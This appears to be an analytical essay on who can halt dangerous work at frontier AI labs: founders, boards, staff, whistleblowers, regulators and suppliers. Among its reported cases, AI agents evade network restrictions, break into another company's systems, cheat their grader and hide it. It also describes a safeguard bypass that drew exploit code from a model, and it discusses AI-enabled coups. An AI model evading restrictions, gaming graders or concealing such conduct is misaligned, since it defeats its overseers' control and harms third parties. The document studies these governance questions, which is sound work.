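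The best reply is that these guardians failed because they were too weak. Unilever found a way around Ben & Jerry's independent directors, and OpenAI's staff and investors forced its board to retreat. The same two cases could support giving guardians firmer legal powers, better preparation and some support among the staff. A kill switch would deter guardians from reckless decisions, but also from halting a dangerous and profitable model, which is what they are there to do. These are also only the cases that became public. Nobody has counted the private disputes of the previous twenty years, some of which Ben & Jerry's directors may have won.

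A larger body of evidence comes from Europe, especially Denmark, where charitable foundations with self-appointing boards own many ordinary businesses. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, review the research and find that these businesses generally perform as well financially as comparable companies, often with less risk and more stability. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds most of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but owns only about 28% of it, close to the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. In 2025 it forced out the company's chairman and six other directors, and its decision stood.

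That dispute was about the company's weakening position in the American market, so other investors had little reason to side with the old board. Investors would put up more resistance to a foundation that cost them money for the sake of public safety. Most of the research also measures financial performance, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that evidence on social benefits is scarcer. Still, the research shows that businesses can prosper for decades under guardians whom investors cannot remove, so what happened at Ben & Jerry's looks less like the natural result of the design.

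### How investors removed Uber's founder

Investors can sometimes force out a founder without holding a majority of the votes. In early 2017 Uber, the ride-hailing company led by its co-founder Travis Kalanick, had a series of scandals. A former engineer published an account of sexual harassment that managers had ignored. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued over stolen trade secrets, and The New York Times revealed that Uber had used software to evade city inspectors.

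Kalanick had supervoting shares but not a majority of the votes by himself. According to press reports at the time, he and two allies, another co-founder and an early executive, held a majority together. On 20 June, five large investors with about 40% of the votes sent him a letter demanding that he resign as chief executive. He agreed within hours.

He could have fought, but Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and would need to raise more money. The investors who wanted him out included some of Uber's earliest and best-known backers. A public quarrel with them would have scared off new investors and delayed the stock market listing that staff were waiting for to sell their shares. The existing investors also had strong reasons to act, because Uber was private and they could not easily sell their stakes. Those stakes would be worth billions only if the company eventually went public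 in good shape.

Kalanick kept his seat on the board and that September used an earlier agreement to appoint two more directors without consulting the rest of the board. A large investment led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, settled the matter when it closed in January 2018. As part of the deal, Uber abolished supervoting shares.

Uber's investors tolerated Kalanick's aggressive methods for years while the company's value soared. Some said he had hidden the worst of it, which may be true, but the investors moved against him when his conduct threatened the price of their shares. A lab's investors would probably do the same if its founder drove away customers or attracted a criminal investigation. If the founder released a dangerous model that sold well, they would have no comparable reason to intervene before something went wrong.

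Investors can also set conditions only when a founder needs their money or votes. Musk has enough of both, and investors in SpaceX can simply sell their shares. Anthropic is less financially independent than its flotation suggests. Zinner reports that it kept about $117 billion from the share sales but must pay about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026. It may soon need to borrow or sell shares again, and lenders and new shareholders could then set conditions, as SoftBank did.

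### What charity law adds

The law restricts charities in ways it does not restrict companies. A charity's directors must pursue its stated purpose, not just weigh it against profit, and the charity cannot pay out profits to anyone. If an insider takes more than fair value from an American charity, federal tax law imposes a penalty of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if the insider does not pay it back. Private foundations, which usually have a single donor or family behind them, face stricter rules and may not buy property from their main donors even at a fair price. Much of the self-enrichment that Bebchuk and Kastiel fear at SpaceX would be illegal in a charity.

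A state's attorney general enforces these duties and can ask a court to recover money, remove directors or close the charity. New York's attorney general sued Donald Trump's foundation in 2018 for using its money to serve his business and political interests. The foundation agreed to dissolve, and a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million.

That dispute was about money, which attorneys general are best equipped to judge. A charity that exists to make AI benefit humanity could cite that purpose to justify either releasing a model or withholding it, and few state lawyers could say which was right. Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose, and donors who sue seldom succeed. Musk, once OpenAI's largest donor, lost his lawsuit against it before a federal jury in May 2026. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that nonprofits may have a severe accountability problem,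 because their boards choose their own successors and no shareholders can vote against them or sue.

Charity law also cannot make a living donor keep giving. The Chan Zuckerberg Biohub is a nonprofit research institute that builds AI models of proteins and cells. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, launched it in 2016, committing $600 million over ten years. In November 2025 they made it the main focus of their philanthropy, with plans to expand its computing power to 10,000 specialised chips by 2028. Its budget depends on the couple regardless of who appoints its directors.

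Even if all of those directors were independent, Chan and Zuckerberg would still have influence over them through funding. The directors could legally refuse a project they thought dangerous, but the couple could legally give less the next year, and the directors would know this before they voted. Charity law protects money that a donor has already given, so it provides little independence to a lab that spends each year's gift as it arrives.

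A large endowment would help, because the couple could not take it back. But it would also weaken Zuckerberg's control of Meta, because most of his fortune is in the shares that give him that control. The couple channel their giving through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a limited liability company rather than a charity, which lets him set shares aside for philanthropy and still vote them.

Anthropic made a similar choice in October 2026 when it committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this structure makes it easier to switch between different kinds of giving. The structure also keeps the shares under Anthropic's control and outside the rules that would bind a charity.

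## Who inside the lab can halt dangerous work

A founder's votes decide who runs a lab, but safety can depend on a single release. Suppose a lab's tests show that a new model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human guidance. If the chief executive wants to release it anyway, some labs have an official or a committee that could stop him, while at others people could only advise against it.

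The table follows this case through six labs. Where a lab's documents name nobody, the entry reflects who controls the company.

| Lab | Who formally decides | Who could stop a release the chief executive wants | Who could dismiss them for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Nobody named; in practice Elon Musk | Nobody | Does not arise |
| DeepSeek | Nobody named; in practice Liang Wenfeng | Nobody | Does not arise |
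| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer, by withholding approval | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Alphabet's chief executive or board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree |
| Anthropic | The chief executive, alongside a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The trust, for four of seven directors; the founders jointly, for three |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board, or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors |

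### Labs where the founder has the last word

xAI (2026) put a new safety framework into effect on 30 June. It lists four dangers to test for, from help with biological weapons to loss of human control, and promises that the lab will develop or release a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". It names nobody who determines this. The framework does give "risk owners" the job of reducing particular risks and watching for incidents, but no authority to stop a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, has a nearly identical passage on governance. OpenAI's version then refers readers to another document that names the decision-maker, and xAI's does not.

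When a model fails its tests, xAI may restrict it to trusted customers, add controls for some users, or reassess the risks. Reassessment makes sense if engineers have improved the safeguards in the meantime. But without a named decision-maker, a chief executive who dislikes the first result can keep ordering assessments until he gets a different one. The current commitment is still firmer than xAI's 2025 framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular review of AI companies by a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks, the earlier framework said that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks found in testing.

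In practice, Musk decides whether to halt dangerous work. He has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, so he might well listen to an employee who brought him alarming test results. But if he disagreed, the employee would have nobody to appeal to, because SpaceX's directors cannot remove him.

DeepSeek has published no safety framework. It has signed Chinese industry commitments under which, according to the Future of Life Institute, each company should designate a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialist teams. Outsiders don't know whether DeepSeek has such a leader or what that person could do if Liang disagreed. Chinese regulators may be a stronger check on him than anyone in the company.

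Under Meta's April 2026 framework, research and product teams review the risks that remain after safeguards, and the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can require more tests or more protection. The Chief AI Officer must approve every model release. On paper, then, one of Zuckerberg's subordinates makes the decision and can say no to him.

Zuckerberg could replace Meta's Chief AI Officer the same day the officer refused to release a model. Meta's directors oversee compliance, but the framework gives them no stated power over releases, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the directors. Naming an official still has some value, because Zuckerberg would have to overrule or dismiss a senior executive to release the model. Colleagues would notice, and journalists would probably hear about it, whereas the same decision at xAI might go unnoticed.

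### Labs where someone else could step in

Google DeepMind's framework is almost as vague as xAI's. It allows a release only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. An earlier version listed several internal councils that might review the lab's response to a danger, but the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body, if any, can now halt a release against the wishes of senior executives. The lab's main safeguard is that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet and could stop a release. But Pichai could also order one over Hassabis's objections, and Alphabet's shareholders judge Pichai mostly on commercial results.

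Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the policy and approving decisions to develop or release models. The chief executive makes the final judgement on whether the risk assessment is good enough. The two then promptly send their decision, the risk report and the internal feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 in July.

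The board and the trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it, and the Institute found it unclear whether either body can veto it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule giving the board the final say on releases. The directors could presumably still stop a release, since they can dismiss the chief executive, but they would have to act quickly and rely on a report from the executives they were overruling.

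Anthropic's executives need both the board and the trust to approve the report first if a major part of their case for a model is that it adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose, an argument Anthropic calls marginal risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes this rule. The rule targets the right argument, because every lab can make it about every other lab, and all of them could then lower their standards together. But the executives choose how to justify a release, so they can avoid the vote by saying that their safeguards are sufficient.

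OpenAI has the longest chain of review. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff report on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. He doesn't have to wait for the group's advice. He also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, so he could decline to reappoint anyone who objected too often.

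The group can only advise the chief executive, but the board can reverse his decision. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted this in an agreement with California's attorney general during its 2025 restructuring. No other lab in the table has given an internal body such an explicit power, and Altman has no votes he could use to remove the committee's members.

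The committee can require reports from OpenAI's leaders, but it still depends on Altman's staff to run the tests and describe the results honestly. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the committee has lost its best source of evidence.

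OpenAI faced a case much like the imagined one that same month. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its framework. OpenAI was already dealing with a security breach by its own AI agents. It paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and said that the company had greatly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

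The release alone did not break the framework, which allows OpenAI to release a model at that level if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's public account of the training pause, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributes the pause to "we". It does not say who ordered the pause or whether the advisory group or the committee took part, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone made OpenAI slow down.

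AI companies' safety frameworks often leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover written commitments, so a lab with poor documents might still make careful decisions.

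Governance was also where the typical company lagged furthest behind its peers' best practice. A lab that copied the strongest commitment on each governance point would have scored 75%, while the median score was 20%. A founder may have good reasons to move fast, but they hardly explain failing to specify who can stop a release, which requires no scientific breakthrough.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

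A written power to halt work may fail when someone tries to use it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that an authority to stop is "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. OpenAI's committee has not yet been publicly tested. The nearest precedent is an earlier OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman. The other four had the legal right to dismiss Altman and did so, but they needed the company to keep working without him. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion,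 which the crisis had put in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed the letter.

OpenAI's directors could not run an AI lab without researchers. The board's charitable mission did not help, because the staff could do the same work at Microsoft. The directors gave way and let Altman return.

The review attributed Altman's firing to a loss of trust, not to safety concerns such as whether to release a dangerous model. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but hastily, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. They barely explained the decision to staff. A board that could show employees frightening test results might keep many of them on its side.

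The committee's power to block a release looks more usable than the old board's power to remove Altman, a popular leader, because staff would keep their jobs, their chief executive and most of the value of their shares. The committee would find a halt much harder to sustain if it lasted for months while competitors took OpenAI's customers, or if Altman threatened to resign over it.

### Halts that leaders choose

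Leaders find it easier to halt their own work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

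Amodei made the announcement eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The new shareholders have almost no votes, so he could ignore any complaints. This supports the argument that founder control can protect cautious decisions, although at Anthropic the founders share that control with one another and with the trust.

The delay may not achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week delay could plausibly have so small an effect if Anthropic's researchers keep finding improvements while the big training run waits, and if rival labs carry on. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so its precision is doubtful. It also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay could be worth more if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious weakness in its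 security.

Nobody compelled Amodei to stop, and the decision to resume is largely his too. Musk has the same freedom. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that when Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Musk replied "Dario is right". Musk could have paused training at xAI that day without consulting anybody. A voluntary halt is useful when a leader recognises the danger. In the imagined case, the chief executive has seen the test results and still wants to go ahead, so someone else has to stop him.

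### Staff who refuse or resign

Employees are often the first to see a problem, but they may not recognise it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around restrictions on their internet access between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July.

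OpenAI has since given some of its staff limited power to halt work. Automated monitors watch its stronger models during certain kinds of training and testing. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This resembles Rosenbacke and colleagues' example of the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory. The cord works because managers are not allowed to punish anyone for pulling it. OpenAI's teams have no similar power over a release that Altman has approved.

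Staff can still refuse to work on something, and they have the most leverage when many refuse together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Its managers needed those engineers, who could easily find other jobs. But Google has since dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons and now seeks military work.

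The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 was much larger, and it restored a chief executive whom the board had tried to remove. Staff leverage therefore doesn't reliably favour safety. Employees with valuable shares lose money when their lab halts a product, and they may trust a leader they know over directors they have never met. A founder who is popular with staff can count on their support against a board, though he hardly needs it if he already controls the votes.

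Employees who resign one at a time put less pressure on a leader than those who resign together. At least six of the eleven people who founded xAI with Musk had left by February 2026. Their stated reasons varied, and few mentioned safety. One was ill, and another left to start a firm that would invest in AI safety research, among other things. Musk kept control and hired other people.

xAI's safety staff have left too. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of its small safety team had recently announced their departures, around the time that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. By the summer the Future of Life Institute could find no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the lab. Hirschman, the economist who distinguished voice from exit, worried that the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. Each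 departure may embarrass Musk briefly, but it also removes someone who might have objected the next time.

Staff also left other labs in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives".

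Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's methods for keeping models under control, stayed. He said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He kept his job after saying so, which shows that he has real freedom to speak. Amodei called for an industry slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation, which may be a coincidence, and Anthropic delayed its next model two months later. It isn't possible to tell how much Coxon's or Hubinger's public criticism contributed.

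### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can alert people with more power. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier labs who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The largest labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on their response to anyone who uses it. Illinois's SB 315 has matching provisions, according to the Future of Life Institute.

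The Californian protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who trained models, would probably fall outside it. His complaint that the whole industry was moving too fast might not have qualified either, because it did not identify a specific danger. Other laws may protect some of the employees it leaves out, but they would need a lawyer to be sure.

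A whistleblower's report does not by itself stop a release, even when the law protects the whistleblower. If an xAI employee told the state's attorney general that Musk was about to release a dangerous model, the law would forbid xAI to retaliate, but xAI could still release the model while officials worked out what the report meant. Whistleblowing therefore works better against a danger that builds over months than against a release that is days away.

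In the summer of 2026, the Institute used 29 criteria to score the whistleblowing policies of nine companies, with a maximum score of 10. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7, xAI 1.0 and DeepSeek 0. A company got no points for a criterion if the Institute lacked the information to judge it, so the low scores partly reflect secrecy.

One criterion, a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, applies directly to the imagined complaint about the chief executive. OpenAI and Google got full marks on it. Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek got zero, although Anthropic does send complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a member of the board. Meta is developing a procedure that will send reports about AI risks to the Chief AI Officer, among others. An employee who thought the Chief AI Officer had approved a dangerous model would therefore be reporting the concern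 to that same officer.

A good policy also does little to protect people who speak out if the company punishes them for it. OpenAI used to make departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this practice in 2024 after the public learned of it. In January 2026 it dismissed an executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, accusing her of sexual discrimination, which she denied. An arbitrator has barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her book is not about frontier models, but the case may discourage others at Meta from speaking out.

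None of the nine companies earned points for checking, in the year after an investigation, whether managers had retaliated against the person who reported. A manager who waits six months before blocking that person's promotion may therefore never have to explain the decision.

### When AI does the researchers' work

Refusal, resignation and whistleblowing all depend on the lab needing human staff. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that need. The paper is mainly about how a small group might seize power in a country, and it lists the heads of AI labs among those who could try.

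No leader has ever been able to act alone. Generals need soldiers, presidents need officials, and the head of a lab needs engineers. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn others, so a leader has to avoid plans that too many of them would find intolerable. If AI systems can do the same work, the leader no longer needs these people's consent. A developer could also train those systems to obey one person, openly or in secret, and a leader could keep the most capable ones for himself. People outside a small circle might not know what the lab was doing, let alone be able to stop it.

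Today a chief executive who wants to release a dangerous model needs engineers to finish it, test it and keep it running. If AI agents did all of that, the whole safety team could resign without delaying the release. There would also be fewer potential whistleblowers, because fewer people would see the test results.

Labs are already shifting work from staff to AI. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and automated systems now carry out the first stages of its monitoring. A founder can gain power over staff before AI replaces all of them, because a founder who needs 50 people instead of 1,000 can choose the 50 for their loyalty and pay them enough to stay. But each of those 50 would be harder to replace, so a few refusals could disrupt the lab more than they would now.

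AI systems might also refuse dangerous work. A developer can train a model to reject orders that would cause serious harm, whoever gives them. Such a model would be a check on its owner, but the owner controls the training. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's rules forbid its models from ever resisting shutdown, and Microsoft has proposed that its own must never resist correction. These are sensible protections against a model with bad aims, but they also mean that a leader who disliked a model's refusals could have them trained out, as long as some person or other model would do the retraining.

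Davidson and his co-authors also assume that a leader could rely on his AI workforce. The agents at OpenAI that evaded their restrictions also cheated the system that graded them and tried to hide the cheating. They were not loyal to Altman or anyone else. A founder who replaced his researchers with agents like these would escape his employees' objections but might lose control of his lab. That gives a prudent founder a reason to keep human staff, though the reason will weaken as labs get better at making models obedient.

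Automation shifts leverage from employees to whoever has legal control of a lab, so its effect on accountability depends on who that is. In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated the board because the company was worthless without them. If AI agents had been able to keep it running, the directors could have let 700 people go to Microsoft and stood by their decision to dismiss the chief executive. At xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, the founder has legal control, and automation would remove one of the last checks on him inside the company. At OpenAI, the Foundation would gain leverage if it could get control of the systems. The chief executive's team runs the computers and holds the passwords, so a board that had dismissed him would need a way to stop him from locking it out.

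## Who outside the lab can halt it

A founder who can outvote shareholders and replace staff with AI agents still has to obey the law, buy chips and find customers. Governments can order a lab to stop, and the order binds the company no matter who funds it or how its votes are distributed. Suppliers, app stores and customers can withhold something the lab needs. Other outsiders, including most of the experts who test models, can only publish what they find.

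### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent a letter three days later ordering the company to block every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

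The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

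The order's legal basis was shaky. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and a rule about exports that could help military intelligence services in certain countries, such as Russia and China. But it applied the order to foreigners from every country, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls unprecedented. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives only answers and the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing rules did not cover it. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order on 23 June. Anthropic objected publicly but complied.

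The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. If those tests are right, the order was out of proportion to the danger, though officials could not have known that for certain on 12 June.

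Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter which, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. In exchange for Commerce lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

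A letter like this would bind xAI just as firmly, because Musk's votes give him no say over the Commerce Department. But officials might not send him one. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the defence secretary, who had already fallen out with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Officials also have reasons to avoid a fight with Musk, since SpaceX launches American military satellites. He has reasons to avoid one too, since the government is a major customer and licenses his rockets.

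Export controls also have gaps that a founder could use. They restrict foreigners' access to a model, so a lab could keep training with American staff, and could keep serving Americans if it could verify their nationality. They also exempt software that a company has already published widely, and DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. The US Commerce Department can make it harder for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to buy chips, but because the company is in China, only the Chinese government can order him to stop.

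Congress has not set out when the government may block a model. The newer state laws on frontier AI don't fill the gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that California dropped the shutdown requirement it considered in 2024, and that none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived it. Federal testing before release, which xAI has agreed to, is voluntary. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from two members of Congress, would require labs to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

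*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that officials have only blunt tools. The lack of standards is a particular problem when one founder controls a lab, because officials could go easy on a founder who is a political ally and shut down the lab of one who is a critic. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a clear process set out in law.

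### The Grok images

Regulators moved much more slowly against xAI, although the harm was far more obvious. In December 2025 the company let all Grok users create and edit images on X, Musk's social network. People used the feature to digitally undress women and children in photographs. Researchers counted about 3 million sexualised images on X in eight days, about 23,000 of them showing children, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

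| Who acted | When in 2026 | What they did | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | January | Blocked Grok temporarily | Both restored access by early February |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | By 12 January | Opened an investigation into X | Ofcom published an update in October |
| California's attorney general | 14 and 16 January | Opened an investigation, then sent a cease and desist letter | No announced outcome that The Record mentions |
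| European Commission | 26 January | Opened a formal case against X | Unknown |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Sued SpaceX, X and xAI | Awaiting trial |

xAI first restricted the image tools to paying subscribers. Late on 14 January it said it had limited image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). That was two to three weeks after the flood of images began. A report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre credits pressure from European regulators for the wider limits.

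California's letter came two days after the change, so it cannot have caused the change. According to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), the state told xAI to stop creating or disclosing sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, to stop helping others do so, and to confirm within five days what it was doing about the problem. Such a letter threatens a lawsuit but is not a court order, so Musk could have ignored it without being in contempt of court.

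When the European Commission opened its case, an official said it had not found xAI's changes convincing. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and both states allege that Grok can produce them even now. xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it tightened its protections promptly and blames "bad actors" for misusing the tool. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

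Anthropic had to switch off its models before arguing its case, whereas most of the authorities pursuing xAI must prove a breach before they can compel anything. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service or cut off its income, but only while the breach continues, so a company can reduce the harm just enough to weaken the case for an order. Even an urgent temporary order needs nearly as much evidence as a full one. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee that the process is not especially quick and suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent action itself (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*).

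Fines are unlikely to stop Musk. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. Even a million violations would cost $2.5 billion, about 3% of what SpaceX raised when it went public. Ofcom's maximum fine is more serious, at the greater of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. But a founder who doesn't need investors can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and SpaceX's other shareholders would pay much of it. The injunctions that Virginia and Oregon want would be harder to ignore, because a judge can keep raising the penalty for disobedience and can hold executives personally in contempt.

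### What suppliers and customers can withhold

Frontier labs depend heavily on the companies that sell them computing power. Anthropic signed deals for up to $517 billion of it in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. A cloud company could write safety conditions into such a contract and cut off a lab that broke them. There is no well-known case of a chip or cloud supplier doing this to a frontier lab. A supplier that did so would lose a huge customer and, if it had also invested in the lab, part of its investment.

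A report on Fable 5 by researchers at Amazon, which is both a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder in it, led to the government's order. Amazon didn't switch anything off itself, and I doubt it wanted the order.

Suppliers have shut down other kinds of technology company. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with the American right, from their app stores. Amazon then stopped hosting it, and Parler was offline for about a month. A cloud company could not switch off xAI's data centres in the same way, because xAI owns them, while Parler rented its servers. Nvidia could refuse to sell Musk more chips, which would delay his next models, but the chips he already has would keep working.

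App stores have leverage over a product like Grok because many of its users reach it by phone. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps. Neither company did so that month, though either may have pressed xAI in private. Both had conflicts of interest, since Google makes a rival chatbot and Musk was already suing Apple, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT. Removing the apps would have left Grok's website running, and app stores have no control over a model that a lab uses only internally.

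The Pentagon, a large customer, has used its leverage to push an AI lab to be less cautious. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to stop military contractors from using its products in their supply chains. Rozenshtein calls the move legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. The government could put similar pressure on SpaceX in favour of safety, though the Pentagon's record gives little reason to expect this. Musk's money would not fully protect him from such pressure, because SpaceX needs government contracts.

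Insurers and lenders remain theoretical checks. An insurer could refuse to cover a lab that had no independent safety testing, and a bank could demand early repayment if a lab broke its own safety framework. So far insurers have mainly protected themselves. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. Such exclusions leave labs uninsured against those risks without requiring them to do anything differently. A founder as rich as Musk can do without insurance and replace a bank loan with his own money. Anthropic still needs outside money, so it would have to take insurers' and lenders' conditions seriously.

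### A supervisor with a power to halt

Researchers and journalists cannot stop a release, but they can give evidence to people who can. Virginia and Oregon drew heavily on news reports in their lawsuits against Musk's companies. The images were public, so outsiders could count them. Outsiders would have had much less evidence if the danger had come from a model xAI used only internally.

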